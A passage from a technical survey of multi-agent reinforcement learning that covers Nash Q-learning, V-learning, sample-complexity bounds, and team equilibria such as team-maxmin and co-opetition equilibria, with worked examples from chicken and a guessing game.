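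3. Use the players' upper estimates as the payoffs of a stage game, and compute a Nash equilibrium, a correlated equilibrium (CE) or a CCE of it.
4. Average each player's upper and lower estimates over that equilibrium, and go back one step.

The players follow the resulting policy for one episode and update their counts. For each policy, the algorithm computes the gap between each player's upper and lower values at the initial state and keeps the largest. At the end, it outputs the policy for which this largest gap was smallest.

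If the gap between the upper and lower values is ε, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. This is because the lower value is at most what a player gets by following the policy, and the upper value is at least what it could get by deviating. The upper bound follows by backward induction. If the upper values at the next step account for any deviation from there on, so do the upper estimates for the current joint actions. The policy is an equilibrium of the stage game with those estimates as payoffs, so a player's average payoff under it is at least as high as it would be if that player switched to any fixed action.

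The jumps in Nash values that broke the contraction argument are not a problem here. A tiny change in the estimates may still move the players to a completely different equilibrium in the next episode. But each gap is measured for the policy the players have just computed, not against a fixed table Q\* they are trying to approach, so it shrinks as they gather data, whichever equilibrium they select.

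The algorithm needs about

H⁴S² × (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) / ε² episodes

for any of the three equilibrium concepts. It can therefore learn an approximate Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game without Hu and Wellman's conditions on the stage games. However, it inherits two of Nash Q-learning's problems. Step 3 is PPAD-hard for a Nash equilibrium, so a modest number of episodes may still require an impractical amount of computation. The product of the action counts also grows exponentially with the number of players, because the algorithm has to learn about every joint action.

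In general, no algorithm can learn Nash equilibria without an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of players. Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, cite a lower bound showing this even for games with one step, two actions per player and no noise in the payoffs. The lower bound does not apply to CEs and CCEs, and researchers soon found algorithms that learn them with far less data.

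### V-learning

When players repeat a one-shot game, their play approaches the set of CCEs if no player could have earned noticeably more on average by always choosing the same action. A no-regret rule guarantees this for the player using it, whatever the others do, and doesn't need a table of joint actions.

Bai and colleagues showed that in games with several states, no-regret learning that compares whole policies instead of single actions is computationally hard against an arbitrary opponent, even with two states and two actions per player. A fast method would also solve "learning parity with noise", which cryptographers believe is hard. V-learning instead runs a separate no-regret rule for every state and step.

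Three groups published versions for general-sum games in October 2021. The account by Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, is the most general, because it works with any no-regret rule that meets a stated bound. Each player keeps a value Vₕ(s) for every step h and state s, a count of its visits and a set of probabilities for its own actions. It starts with the highest possible values and equal probabilities, and then does the following at each step:

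1. Draw an action from the current probabilities.
2. Observe its own reward r and the next state s′.
3. Update the state's value by

Vₕ(s) ← (1 − αₜ) Vₕ(s) + αₜ [ r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + βₜ ],

   and cap the value used elsewhere at the most the player could still earn.

4. Give the no-regret rule the action and its loss, [ H − r − Vₕ₊₁(s′) ] / H, and get new action probabilities.

For example, suppose H = 10 and an action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with value 4. Its loss is (10 − 1 − 4)/10 = 0.5. Another action that gives no reward but leads to a state with value 8 has a loss of only 0.2, so the rule will tend to make that action more likely.

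The player sees only the loss of the action it took. A common no-regret rule, follow-the-regularised-leader, corrects for this by dividing that loss by the action's probability, with a small adjustment for stability. The loss of an action chosen 10% of the time is therefore multiplied by about ten. The rule gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−ηL), where L is the action's accumulated estimated loss and η controls how strongly the probabilities respond to L.

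A V-learner observes no more than an independent Q-learner does, but it can handle changes in the other players' behaviour. It estimates a state's value using a weighted average of what the player received there, plus the bonus, rather than a maximum over actions. Its no-regret rule also works when an adversary chooses the losses.

The players don't compute an equilibrium during learning, so they don't have to select one. At each state, the guarantee is that no fixed action would have done much better against the others' past behaviour, given the estimated later values. The weighted history of play is therefore approximately a CCE of the stage game. Working backwards from the last step extends this result to the whole game.

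### Shared randomness

The players' latest policies may never settle down, so V-learning outputs a mixture of past policies. Each player executes it as follows:

1. Before the first step, choose a training episode k, with all episodes equally likely.
2. On reaching a state, look up the t visits to that state at the same step before episode k.
3. Choose the i-th of those visits with the weight that its target has in the value, and set k to the episode in which it happened.
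4. Draw an action from the player's own policy in that episode, and repeat from step 2 at the next state.

All the players must choose the same past visits, so Jin and colleagues send everyone the same random seed before play begins. Because the players also see the same states and have the same visit counts, the seed leads them to the same choices without further communication. They still draw their actions separately after choosing a visit.

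Chicken shows why the shared seed matters. Suppose in half of the training episodes the row player dared and the column player swerved, and in the other half they did the reverse. With a shared seed, the players replay one of these two outcomes and each averages 4.5. If they choose past episodes independently, each dares half the time, so they crash in a quarter of runs and the average falls to 3.75.

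A player who deviates from this CCE abandons the scheme before play begins and follows its own policy, which may react to states and past actions but not to the shared seed. The output also depends on the step and the states visited so far, so it is not a stationary CCE. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the result that computing a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard.

Jin and colleagues prove that the players obtain an ε-approximate CCE after about

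H⁵S × max Aᵢ / ε² episodes,

where max Aᵢ is the largest number of actions that any one player has. Song and colleagues obtained the same bound. Mao and Başar (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, used a different no-regret rule and needed H⁶ in place of H⁵.

To learn a correlated equilibrium, the players need a stronger rule with no "swap regret", meaning that a player would not have done noticeably better by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. Jin and colleagues' sample bound is then H⁵S(max Aᵢ)²/ε², and Song and colleagues' is H⁶S(max Aᵢ)²/ε².

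In two-player zero-sum games, V-learning finds an approximate Nash equilibrium with the same H⁵S × max Aᵢ/ε² bound, and the players do not need a shared seed.

### Five players with ten actions each

Five players with ten actions each have 10⁵ = 100,000 joint actions, but the largest individual action count is 10.

| Goal | Multi-Nash-VI | V-learning |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 100,000 × H⁴S²/ε² | 10 × H⁵S/ε² |
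| CE | 100,000 × H⁴S²/ε² | 100 × H⁵S/ε² |
| Nash equilibrium | 100,000 × H⁴S²/ε², with a PPAD-hard step | No guarantee |

With 100 states, ten steps and ε = 1, the CCE bounds are 10 trillion episodes for Multi-Nash-VI and 100 million for V-learning. A sixth player with ten actions would multiply the Multi-Nash-VI bound by ten but change the V-learning bound only through a logarithmic term. The formulas omit constants and describe the worst case, so these figures show how differently the two methods scale but don't predict how many episodes either would need.

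The savings in data do not always extend to memory. Jin and colleagues count up to HSK(A₁ + … + Aₙ) stored numbers for V-learning's output after K episodes. With five players and ten actions each, that is 50 × K numbers for each state and step, compared with 100,000 for a table of joint probabilities. The table is smaller once K exceeds 2,000, far below the 100 million episodes above. V-learning's format saves memory only when there are enough players to make the joint table larger than the training history.

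In some general-sum games, players can learn a Nash equilibrium without needing exponentially many episodes. In a Markov potential game, when one player changes its policy, a single function of everyone's policies rises by exactly as much as that player gains. Common-payoff games are an example, with the shared reward as that function. Song and colleagues' Nash-CA algorithm turns learning in these games into a series of single-player problems. It needs about ΦH³S(A₁ + … + Aₙ)/ε³ episodes, where Φ is the largest value the function can take. In the five-player example, the action counts contribute a factor of 50. Each time a player improves its policy by at least ε, the function also rises by at least ε, so at most about Φ/ε such improvements are possible.

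### Which equilibrium the players get

None of these theorems guarantees the best CCE. They limit how much a player can gain by deviating, and in chicken no player can gain by deviating from any of the three Nash equilibria. V-learners could therefore settle on an equilibrium where one driver always dares and the other always swerves, for a total payoff of 9, even though the best CCE gives 10.5.

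Multi-Nash-VI computes its stage-game equilibria explicitly, so it could choose the CCE with the highest total payoff at each state, but this would not guarantee the highest total for the whole game. Suppose player 1 can stop, which gives each player 3, or continue to a second stage where the players get (2, 8) or (7, 2) if they coordinate and nothing otherwise. The rule picks (2, 8) at the second stage because its total of 10 is higher. Player 1 would then get only 2 by continuing, so it stops, and the total is 6. If the rule had picked (7, 2), player 1 would have continued and the total would have been 9.

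The move to coarse correlated equilibria made learning easier but left open how much the players gain from correlation. That question matters most for teams, whose members may need a particular kind of coordination, not just any distribution from which nobody wants to deviate.

### Less memory and special structure

Later work reduced some of these requirements. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) presents ME-Nash-QL, a version of Nash Q-learning for two-player zero-sum games. The algorithm stores on the order of SABH numbers, about the size of the Q-table, and outputs a single policy for each player that depends only on the current state and step.

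The algorithm splits the value of the next state into a reference value and a correction. It freezes the reference once the upper and lower values are within 1 of each other. From then on, it can use all its data to estimate the average reference value, and the correction is small enough to estimate accurately from less data.

Li and colleagues count individual steps instead of episodes. Their bound is

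H⁴SAB/ε² + H⁷SAB/ε steps,

and they emphasise the first term, which is the larger one when ε is very small. In the same units, optimistic Nash Q-learning needs H⁶SAB/ε² steps. With H = 10 the first term alone would be 100 times better, but the second term cancels this advantage at ε = 0.1, where both algorithms need roughly 100 million × SAB steps. At that horizon, the new bound is better only for a smaller ε.

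The multiplayer version, Multi-ME-Nash-QL, covers general-sum games and needs about H⁴S(A₁ × … × Aₙ)/ε² steps when ε is small. Despite its name, it computes CCEs, and its theorem limits the players' average gain from deviating from them. Li and colleagues note that it could compute Nash equilibria instead, but that this step would then be PPAD-hard. The number of steps still depends on the product of the players' action counts, and they leave removing this dependence to future work.

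According to the survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), other researchers developed a version of V-learning that divides the learning at each state into stages based on the number of visits and keeps the H⁵S × max Aᵢ/ε² bound. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts that version to games in which a player's reward depends only on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as total traffic on a road. Its bound has the same form as the one for arbitrary general-sum games, so the extra structure has not yet improved the sample bound. The paper leaves learning a CE or a Nash equilibrium in these games as an open problem.

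### Beyond tables

All these bounds grow with the number of states. Li and colleagues mention Go as an application with a long horizon and put its number of states at 2³⁶¹, or about 5 × 10¹⁰⁸. No computer could store a table of that size, so a practical learner has to estimate values for states it has never seen.

Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo's finite-sample guarantee for Nash Q-learning covers general-sum games in which a weighted sum of known features can represent the values. The amount of data needed then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Their algorithm must still solve stage games for Nash equilibria, and using features does not make that computation easier.

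Deep learning replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. Ding develops Nash-DQN and Nash-DQN-Exploiter for two-player zero-sum games and tests them on small tabular games and two-player video games. The bounds for tables don't automatically carry over to neural networks, because updating the estimate for one state can change the estimates for others.

Like V-learning, the actor-dual-critic method from 2026 uses only a player's own payoffs. Its guarantee covers only zero-sum and common-payoff games, whereas V-learning's covers all general-sum games with a fixed number of steps, but only for reaching a CCE.

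One can also replace the Nash equilibrium with a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. In chicken, a leader who commits to daring gets 7 and the follower gets 2, so naming a leader settles which equilibrium the players use. In discounted games, the Q-value iteration update with this rule is a contraction if the game is two-player zero-sum, where the leader's best commitment gives the minimax value, or common-payoff, where it gives the largest entry in the table. The iteration does not converge in all general-sum games. In Zinkevich and colleagues' two-state game, the Stackelberg rule produces the same five-round cycle as the Nash, CE and CCE rules.

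## 1997 to 2025: teams whose members want different things

If the players' tables and strategies converge in Nash Q-learning, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the stochastic game, and every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). However, the algorithm can't return a CCE that correlates the players' choices. It computes a separate strategy for each player at every state, so no selection rule can make it output a plan such as tossing a coin to decide which driver dares in chicken. This limits the two drivers to a total payoff of 28/3, while the best CCE gives them 10.5.

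Nash Q-learning also doesn't search for the equilibrium that is best for a team. The players can add a selection rule that favours high total payoffs, but it only chooses among the Nash equilibria of each stage game. If learning goes wrong, the players may not even reach a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). For example, if two drivers each select the equilibrium they prefer, both dare and get 0. Either could get 2 by swerving while the other dares, so this outcome is not a CCE. V-learning guarantees an approximate CCE even when the players' policies never converge, but Nash Q-learning doesn't.

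If a team's members share a payoff and face no adversary, correlating their actions cannot raise the best payoff they can get. No average over joint actions can exceed the largest entry in their payoff table, so a single joint action at each state is as good as any correlated plan. The members still have to agree on one of the best joint actions, a problem that optimal adaptive learning solves. Correlation can raise a team's payoff only if the members want different things, as in chicken, or if the team has to be unpredictable to an adversary.

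### Team-maxmin equilibrium

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied teams that share a payoff and face a single adversary with opposed interests. The members can agree on their strategies before play but can't communicate during it, so they randomise independently. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, restates the definitions. Let u(x, y) be each member's expected payoff when the members use strategies x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the adversary uses y. A team-maxmin profile is a choice of x that achieves

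max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ].

This is the value that minimax-Q uses, except that x ranges only over combinations of independent strategies. A team-maxmin equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the members play a combination that attains this value.

Von Stengel and Koller proved that every team-maxmin profile is part of a Nash equilibrium, and that no Nash equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff. The second result is easier to prove. In any Nash equilibrium (x\*, y\*), the adversary plays a best response, so the team gets the minimum of u(x\*, y) over y. This can't exceed the team-maxmin value, which is the largest such minimum over all x.

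The existence result is harder to prove because the adversary needs a best response that leaves no team member with a reason to deviate, and not every best response does. Iimura's proof adds up the changes in the team's payoff from replacing each member's strategy alone. Suppose some set of replacements made this sum positive whatever the adversary did. Then every member could switch to its replacement with a small probability ε. The chance that two members switch at once is only of order ε², so for small ε the single switches dominate, and the team's guaranteed payoff would rise. But the team's original profile already had the highest guaranteed payoff, so no such set of replacements exists. By a minimax theorem, the adversary therefore has a single strategy against which no member gains by switching alone.

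All team-maxmin equilibria of a game give the team the same payoff. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) presents this as an answer to the equilibrium selection problem, at least for teams that can agree on a profile in advance.

### A guessing game

The earlier example of two teammates and an adversary who guesses their choice shows what a team loses by playing independently. Each teammate scores 1 if their choices match and the adversary guesses wrong, and 0 otherwise.

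| Members choose | Adversary guesses A | Adversary guesses B |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0 | 1 |
| Both B | 1 | 0 |
| One A, one B | 0 | 0 |

If the members choose independently, playing A with probabilities p and q, their expected payoff is (1 − p)(1 − q) against a guess of A and pq against a guess of B. The product of these payoffs is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. So the smaller payoff is at most 1/4, which the members achieve by each choosing A half the time.

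If the members correlate their play using a shared coin that the adversary can't see, they always match and their expected payoff is 1/2. No plan guarantees more, because an adversary who guesses at random catches half of all matches.

In the team-maxmin equilibrium, the adversary must also guess A half the time. Every guess gives the team 1/4, so the adversary has no reason to prefer one. But if it guessed A 60% of the time, a member could raise the team's payoff to 0.3 by always choosing B.

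The game has two other Nash equilibria, and both give the team 0. In one, both members choose A and the adversary guesses A. A member who switches alone only causes a mismatch, which gains the team nothing. The other equilibrium is the same with B in place of A. Nash Q-learning could settle on any of the three. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) uses a relabelled version of this game to show that the ratio of the team's payoff in the best Nash equilibrium to its payoff in the worst can be infinite.

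Even at the best Nash equilibrium, the members could do better by changing their strategies together. If both switched to always choosing A, they would get 1/2 against an adversary who guesses at random, but neither can achieve this by switching alone. The order of commitment therefore matters, which it doesn't in a two-player zero-sum game. Independent members who commit first can guarantee 1/4, but an adversary who commits first can only limit them to 1/2. *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019) measures this difference for two teams of k independent members. With two actions per member and payoffs between −1 and 1, it can be as large as 2(1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ), which is 1 for pairs and 1.75 for teams of four.

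A team that can correlate its actions avoids this problem because it acts like one player whose actions are the team's joint actions. A linear program then finds its best plan. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (2020) points out that no member has an incentive to deviate from such a plan, because all members have the same payoff.

The shared coin and the adversary's random guess form a correlated equilibrium (CE) of the three-player game, and so a CCE. No CCE gives the team more than 1/2, because under any CCE the adversary does at least as well as it could with its best fixed guess against the team's overall play, and that guess holds the team to at most 1/2 however the team plays. By the same argument, whenever the members share a payoff and the adversary's is the opposite, the team's best CCE gives the team exactly its correlated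 maxmin value. In the guessing game, Nash Q-learning can reach at most half of that value.

### What independence costs

The loss from acting independently can be much larger. Basilico and colleagues consider a game in which every player has m actions and the team scores 1 only if all its members and the adversary choose the same one. With n players, including the adversary, the team's expected score is 1/m if its members can correlate their actions and 1/mⁿ⁻¹ if they must randomize independently, a ratio of mⁿ⁻². For four members with five actions each, the expected scores are 1/5 and 1/625, which differ by a factor of 125.

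They also prove that the ratio never exceeds this when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In the proof, one member keeps its action frequencies from the best correlated plan, and every other member mixes equally among the actions it uses in that plan. Each joint action in the plan then occurs with at least 1/mⁿ⁻² of its original probability, so the team keeps at least that fraction of its payoff.

Schulman and Vazirani note that having each member keep its own frequencies gives no useful bound. For example, suppose a plan has two members both choose B 1% of the time and both choose A otherwise. If they instead randomise independently at those rates, they both choose B only 0.01% of the time, and the adversary may have chosen a strategy that makes the team's payoff depend entirely on that outcome.

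In most random games, though, teams lose little by playing independently. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 games for each of many sizes, with three to five players. For two-member teams with many actions, correlated play gave on average only about 1.15 times the payoff of independent play. They suggest that large random games often have good equilibria in which players use only a few actions, which leaves a team with little randomness to correlate. In games modelled on price competition between firms, however, correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

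Correlation can also make the computation easier. Finding a team-maxmin equilibrium is NP-hard in general, even for a fixed number of players, whereas the correlated version can be found with a linear program. But the program has one unknown for each of the team's joint actions, so it would have about 9.8 million for a team of ten members with five actions each.

### Averaging away a disagreement

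*Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (Zhang, 2026), first posted in December 2025, drops the assumption that team members share a payoff. Its motivating example is international negotiation. In 2022, most countries accepted a United Nations agreement on biodiversity, but the Democratic Republic of Congo objected because the deal did not meet its funding demands.

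One way to handle such disagreements is to ignore them and give every member the team's average payoff. Zhang adds an adversary to the game of chicken to show what can go wrong. The adversary has one action that is always best for it, and when it takes that action, the two drivers play ordinary chicken. Averaging the drivers' payoffs gives the following game.

| | Dare | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 0 | 4.5 |
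| **Chicken** | 4.5 | 6 |

Swerving is now always better, so the only equilibrium is for both drivers to swerve, for an apparent total of 12. But the drivers' real payoffs haven't changed, so each is still tempted to dare, and if both do, they crash and get nothing.

Zhang defines the Price of Ignoring Heterogeneity as the team's total in its best stable correlated plan minus its total after everyone who wants to deviate has done so. In this game it is 10.5 − 0 = 10.5, although Zhang's proof gives it as infinite. It can grow without limit if the payoffs change. Suppose a driver who dares alone gets m, the other driver, who swerves, gets m − 5, two swerving drivers get m − 1 each, and both drivers still get 0 in a crash. The best stable total is then 2(m − 1) − 6/(m − 3), which grows with m, while the total after both deviate is always 0.

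The loss is this large only if both drivers deviate at the same moment. If only one does, the team gets 2m − 5 and loses less than 3, however large m is. Averaging the payoffs gives an unstable recommendation, but how much the team loses depends on how its members respond.

### Co-opetition equilibrium

Zhang's alternative, the co-opetition equilibrium (CoE), lets the team correlate its actions but respects each member's own payoff. It consists of a distribution P over the team's joint actions and a separate strategy y for the adversary, such that

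- y is a best response to P;
- given y, no member gains by disobeying its recommendation after seeing it.

The second condition is the CE condition applied only to the team. For every member i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, y) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, y) ] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the joint actions a₋ᵢ of the other members.

Every Nash equilibrium is a CoE, for the same reason that every Nash equilibrium is a CE. Since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, every finite game between a team and an adversary has a CoE.

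Every CoE is also a CE of the whole game. A mediator could draw the adversary's action from y, separately from the team's joint action, and recommend it. The adversary would learn nothing about the team from this advice, and would already be willing to take any action that y uses. Zhang also proves that a CE is a CoE exactly when the adversary's action is independent of the team's joint action. Nash equilibria are therefore a subset of CoEs, which are a subset of CEs, which are a subset of CCEs.

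In Zhang's game of chicken with an adversary, the best CoE has the drivers use the best CE of ordinary chicken.

The abbreviations CoE and CCE are easy to confuse, especially because Zhang also mentions a "Coarse CoE", in which members must accept or reject the plan before they hear their recommendations.

| Concept | Can members' actions be linked? | Can the adversary's action be linked to the team's? | When can a member decide to deviate? |
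|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | No | No | Before play |
| CoE | Yes | No | After its recommendation |
| Coarse CoE | Yes | No | Before its recommendation |
| CE | Yes | Yes | After its recommendation |
| CCE | Yes | Yes | Before its recommendation |

Someone who wants a team to coordinate against an adversary usually wants a CoE or a Coarse CoE. An algorithm that guarantees only a CCE might correlate the team's actions with the adversary's.

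### An adversary who ignores the mediator

Zhang uses another three-player game to show why that link is a problem. Players 1 and 2 are the team, and player 3 is the adversary. Player 1 always gets 0. If player 1 chooses a certain action, the other two play chicken. Suppose a mediator recommends the best correlated equilibrium (CE) of chicken to them, in which both swerve half the time and each dares alone a quarter of the time.

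If everyone obeys, player 2 gets 5.25, which is also the team's total (Zhang gives 17/4, but the payoffs work out to 21/4). If the adversary ignores its advice, the team still follows the mediator, so player 2 swerves three quarters of the time. The adversary expects 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 from always daring and 5 from always swerving, so it always dares. Player 2 then gets 2 when it swerves and 0 otherwise, and the team's payoff falls to 1.5.

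The adversary gets 5.25 from this, the same as it would have got by obeying, but the team loses 3.75. The team's payoff under the CE therefore depends on the adversary following advice that it has no reason to seek. A CoE removes this dependence because the adversary's strategy is a best response that needs no mediator.

The example works only because the team and the adversary both want to avoid a crash. When all the members share one payoff and the adversary's is its exact opposite, the team gains nothing by linking its actions to the adversary's, so its best CCE gives it no more than its best correlated plan, as in the guessing game.

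### How hard it is to find a CoE

Without an adversary, a linear program can find a team's best correlated equilibrium. Adding an adversary makes the problem much harder, because the members' incentives depend on the adversary's strategy and the adversary's incentives depend on the team's joint strategy. The equilibrium conditions then contain products of unknown probabilities, so they are no longer linear.

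Zhang proves that finding any CoE is PPAD-complete, even in a zero-sum game with two team members and one adversary. The hardness proof starts from an arbitrary two-player game. It makes one player the adversary and teams the other with a dummy, who has only one action and receives whatever payoff brings the total to zero. Because the real member gains nothing by correlating with the dummy, the CoEs of the new game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original one, which are already PPAD-hard to find.

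Finding the CoE with the highest team total is NP-hard. Zhang adapts a construction by Conitzer and Sandholm that turns a logical formula into a two-player game. The game always has an equilibrium in which each player gets 2. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the game also has equilibria in which each player gets 1. After adding the dummy, the team's total is the negative of the adversary's payoff, so the best CoE gives the team −1 if the formula is satisfiable and −2 if it isn't. A fast method for finding the best CoE would therefore decide whether formulas are satisfiable, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

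The problem becomes easy when all the payoffs add up to zero and the members' utilities are "consistent", meaning that whenever a member changes its action, the team's total changes by a fixed positive multiple of the change in that member's own payoff. This holds, for example, if one member always receives 70% of the team's total and another 30%. The team can then act as a single player that chooses joint actions and receives the total payoff, and solve the same linear program as in minimax-Q. At the solution, every joint action the team uses is a best response to the adversary. No member can raise the team's total by changing only its own action, so no member can raise its own payoff that way either.

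Consistent utilities also make the best CoEs interchangeable, as equilibria are in two-player zero-sum games. If the team takes its part from one best CoE and the adversary takes its part from another, the result is still a best CoE. Zhang gives a small game without consistent utilities in which this combination is not an equilibrium, so the two sides would again have to agree on which equilibrium to play.

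Zhang describes the consistent games as a broad class. It allows unequal shares, but it doesn't allow a member to gain at the team's expense. This rules out chicken, where a driver who switches from swerving to daring against a swerving opponent gains 1 while the team loses 3. Consistent games, the easy case, therefore leave out the kind of disagreement that motivated the concept.

### What Zhang says about Nash Q-learning

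Zhang discusses Hu and Wellman's Nash Q-learning only briefly, writing that it and its variants are meant to compute a Nash equilibrium (NE) among players with different utilities. These algorithms require independent strategies and "converge to NE, not CoE". Zhang knows of no existing multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm that computes a CoE in general adversarial team games where teammates have different utilities.

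The phrase "not CoE" conflicts with Zhang's own theorem that every Nash equilibrium is a CoE. If Nash Q-learning converges to a Nash equilibrium, it has found a CoE, though one in which the team doesn't correlate its actions. "Converge" is also an overstatement, because the algorithm isn't guaranteed to converge in general.

The broader statement also needs qualifying, because Multi-Nash-VI can learn an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is also an approximate CoE, in any game with a fixed number of steps, including a one-shot game. The method becomes impractical with many players. But Zhang is right that these methods don't search for correlated plans that satisfy each team member's incentives while the adversary plays independently.

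### Learning in a team

Learning is easier when the members share a reward. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2024) gives an algorithm for infinite-horizon games in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the members' shared reward. The algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium using data and computation that grow only polynomially with the size of the game. Its bounds depend on the sum of the members' action counts instead of their product.

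This doesn't contradict the hardness results for stationary equilibria, because those concern games without a shared team reward. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals note in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* that finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game between such a team and one adversary is CLS-complete. CLS is a subclass of PPAD whose problems one can approach by repeated small improvements, as in gradient descent.

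However, the algorithm for these stochastic games guarantees only that it will reach some Nash equilibrium. In the guessing game, it could stop at an equilibrium that gives the team nothing, and even the best equilibrium gives the team only half of what a shared coin would.

Team-Fictitious Play shows how members can learn to correlate without a mediator. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2024), in *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games*, designed it for one-shot games that teams repeat many times. Everyone keeps a record of how often each opposing team has used each of its joint actions. In every round:

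1. Each team picks one member at random, and its other members repeat their last actions.
2. That member works out its expected payoff from each action, assuming that its teammates repeat their last actions and that the opposing teams play according to their records.
3. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where τ is a small positive number that controls how much it explores.

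In the guessing game, suppose the adversary has guessed A half the time and a member's teammate last chose A. The member expects 1/2 from A and nothing from B. With τ = 0.1, it chooses A more than 99% of the time. As long as the adversary keeps guessing A and B equally often, the members match on over 99% of rounds in the long run, and their matches are split equally between A and B. Against random guesses, they earn about 0.497 per round on average, almost as much as they would with a shared coin.

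Members of a team can have different payoffs, but each team must have a potential function, which changes by exactly as much as a member's payoff whenever that member changes its action. The teams' potentials must add up to zero, and each must be a sum of terms that each involve only one opposing team. Under these conditions, Donmez and colleagues prove that the teams' average play approaches a point at which the teams' possible gains from changing their joint strategies add up to at most τ log |A|, where |A| is the number of joint actions of all the players. For the guessing game with τ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.21.

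The theorem is about long-run averages. From one round to the next, the members usually repeat a successful match, so an adversary who guessed that they would repeat their last choice would be right most of the time. The guarantee covers opponents who follow the same learning rule or a fixed strategy, but not opponents who look for patterns in the members' choices.

When team members want different things, the outcome with the highest potential may also differ from the one with the highest total payoff. Chicken has a potential of 1 when exactly one driver dares, 0 when both swerve and −1 when both dare. If two drivers use Team-Fictitious Play with no opposing team, one will therefore dare while the other swerves on nearly every round, for a total payoff of 9, which is less than the 10.5 they could get from the best correlated equilibrium.

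In simulations with two teams of four, Team-Fictitious Play came close to the point where neither team could gain by changing its strategy. Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret rule, did not. It is guaranteed only to approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs), which includes outcomes where a team fails to coordinate. Donmez and colleagues extended their method to stochastic games with a fixed number of steps and tested it on a game with two states and ten steps. The teams' potential gains from changing strategy also fell to nearly zero in that game, but the convergence theorem covers only repeated one-shot games.

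### Replacing the Nash operator

Zhang doesn't propose a learning algorithm, so readers have to infer from the results for one-shot games and value iteration what it would take to replace the Nash operator in Nash Q-learning with one that suits a team.

When there is no adversary, the players can use correlated Q-learning with the utilitarian rule, which chooses the correlated equilibrium with the highest total value at each state. For example, if a state gives no immediate reward and leads to a game of chicken, it is worth 4.725 to each driver under this rule and 4.2 under the mixed Nash equilibrium, with γ = 0.9. But the values may cycle instead of converging, and these choices don't always give the highest total for the whole game.

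When a team faces an adversary and its members disagree, the players would have to find a CoE at every step, which is PPAD-hard, or the best CoE, which is NP-hard. Even a perfect solver wouldn't make the algorithm converge. If player 2 in Zinkevich and colleagues' two-state game is the adversary and player 1 has a dummy teammate with only one action, a CoE, like a CE or a CCE, requires the player who moves to take its best action, so value iteration goes through the same five-round cycle.

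**An adversary and members with proportional rewards.** Suppose the adversary's reward is always minus the team's total, and each member receives a fixed share of that total. The team can run minimax-Q as if it were one player:

1. Keep a single table Q(s, a, b) of the team's total reward, where a is the team's joint action and b is the adversary's action.
2. On reaching s′, solve the linear program for consistent utilities with Q(s′, ·, ·) as the team's payoffs, and call the result V(s′).
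3. Move Q(s, a, b) towards r + γV(s′), where r is the team's total reward.
4. When playing to win, draw the team's joint action at each state from the program's solution, using randomness that the adversary can't see.

The convergence proof for minimax-Q applies unchanged, because it doesn't depend on whether one person or several carry out the maximising player's action. In the limit, the team has a best CoE at every state.

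The members' shares must be the same in every state. If a member receives 90% of the team's reward in one part of the game and 10% in another, an action that moves play from the second part to the first might lower the team's future total from 10 to 8 but raise this member's own future reward from 1 to 7.2. Although the rewards are proportional within each state, the Q-values are not, because they include future rewards from states where the shares differ.

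The randomness in step 4 must also stay hidden from the adversary. V-learning gives every player the shared seed, which is acceptable for a CCE but would let an adversary predict the team's moves.

When team members have the same reward, face an adversary with the opposite reward, and can't share randomness hidden from it, they can keep Nash Q-learning and always select a team-maxmin equilibrium. The team's value at each state is the highest payoff it can guarantee with independent strategies. Like the minimax value, this never changes by more than the largest change in the Q-table, so the update is a contraction. With the usual step sizes and enough exploration, the values therefore converge to those of a stationary Nash equilibrium, and no other stationary Nash equilibrium gives the team more from any state.

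Hu and Wellman's theorem does not cover this case, because the stage games may have neither a global optimal point nor a saddle point, as in the guessing game. This version of Nash Q-learning is also hard to compute, because it must find a team-maxmin equilibrium at every step, which is NP-hard in general. If the players repeat the guessing game forever with γ = 0.9, it converges to a value of 2.5 for each team member, whereas members who share a coin flip that their opponent can't see can get 5 each.
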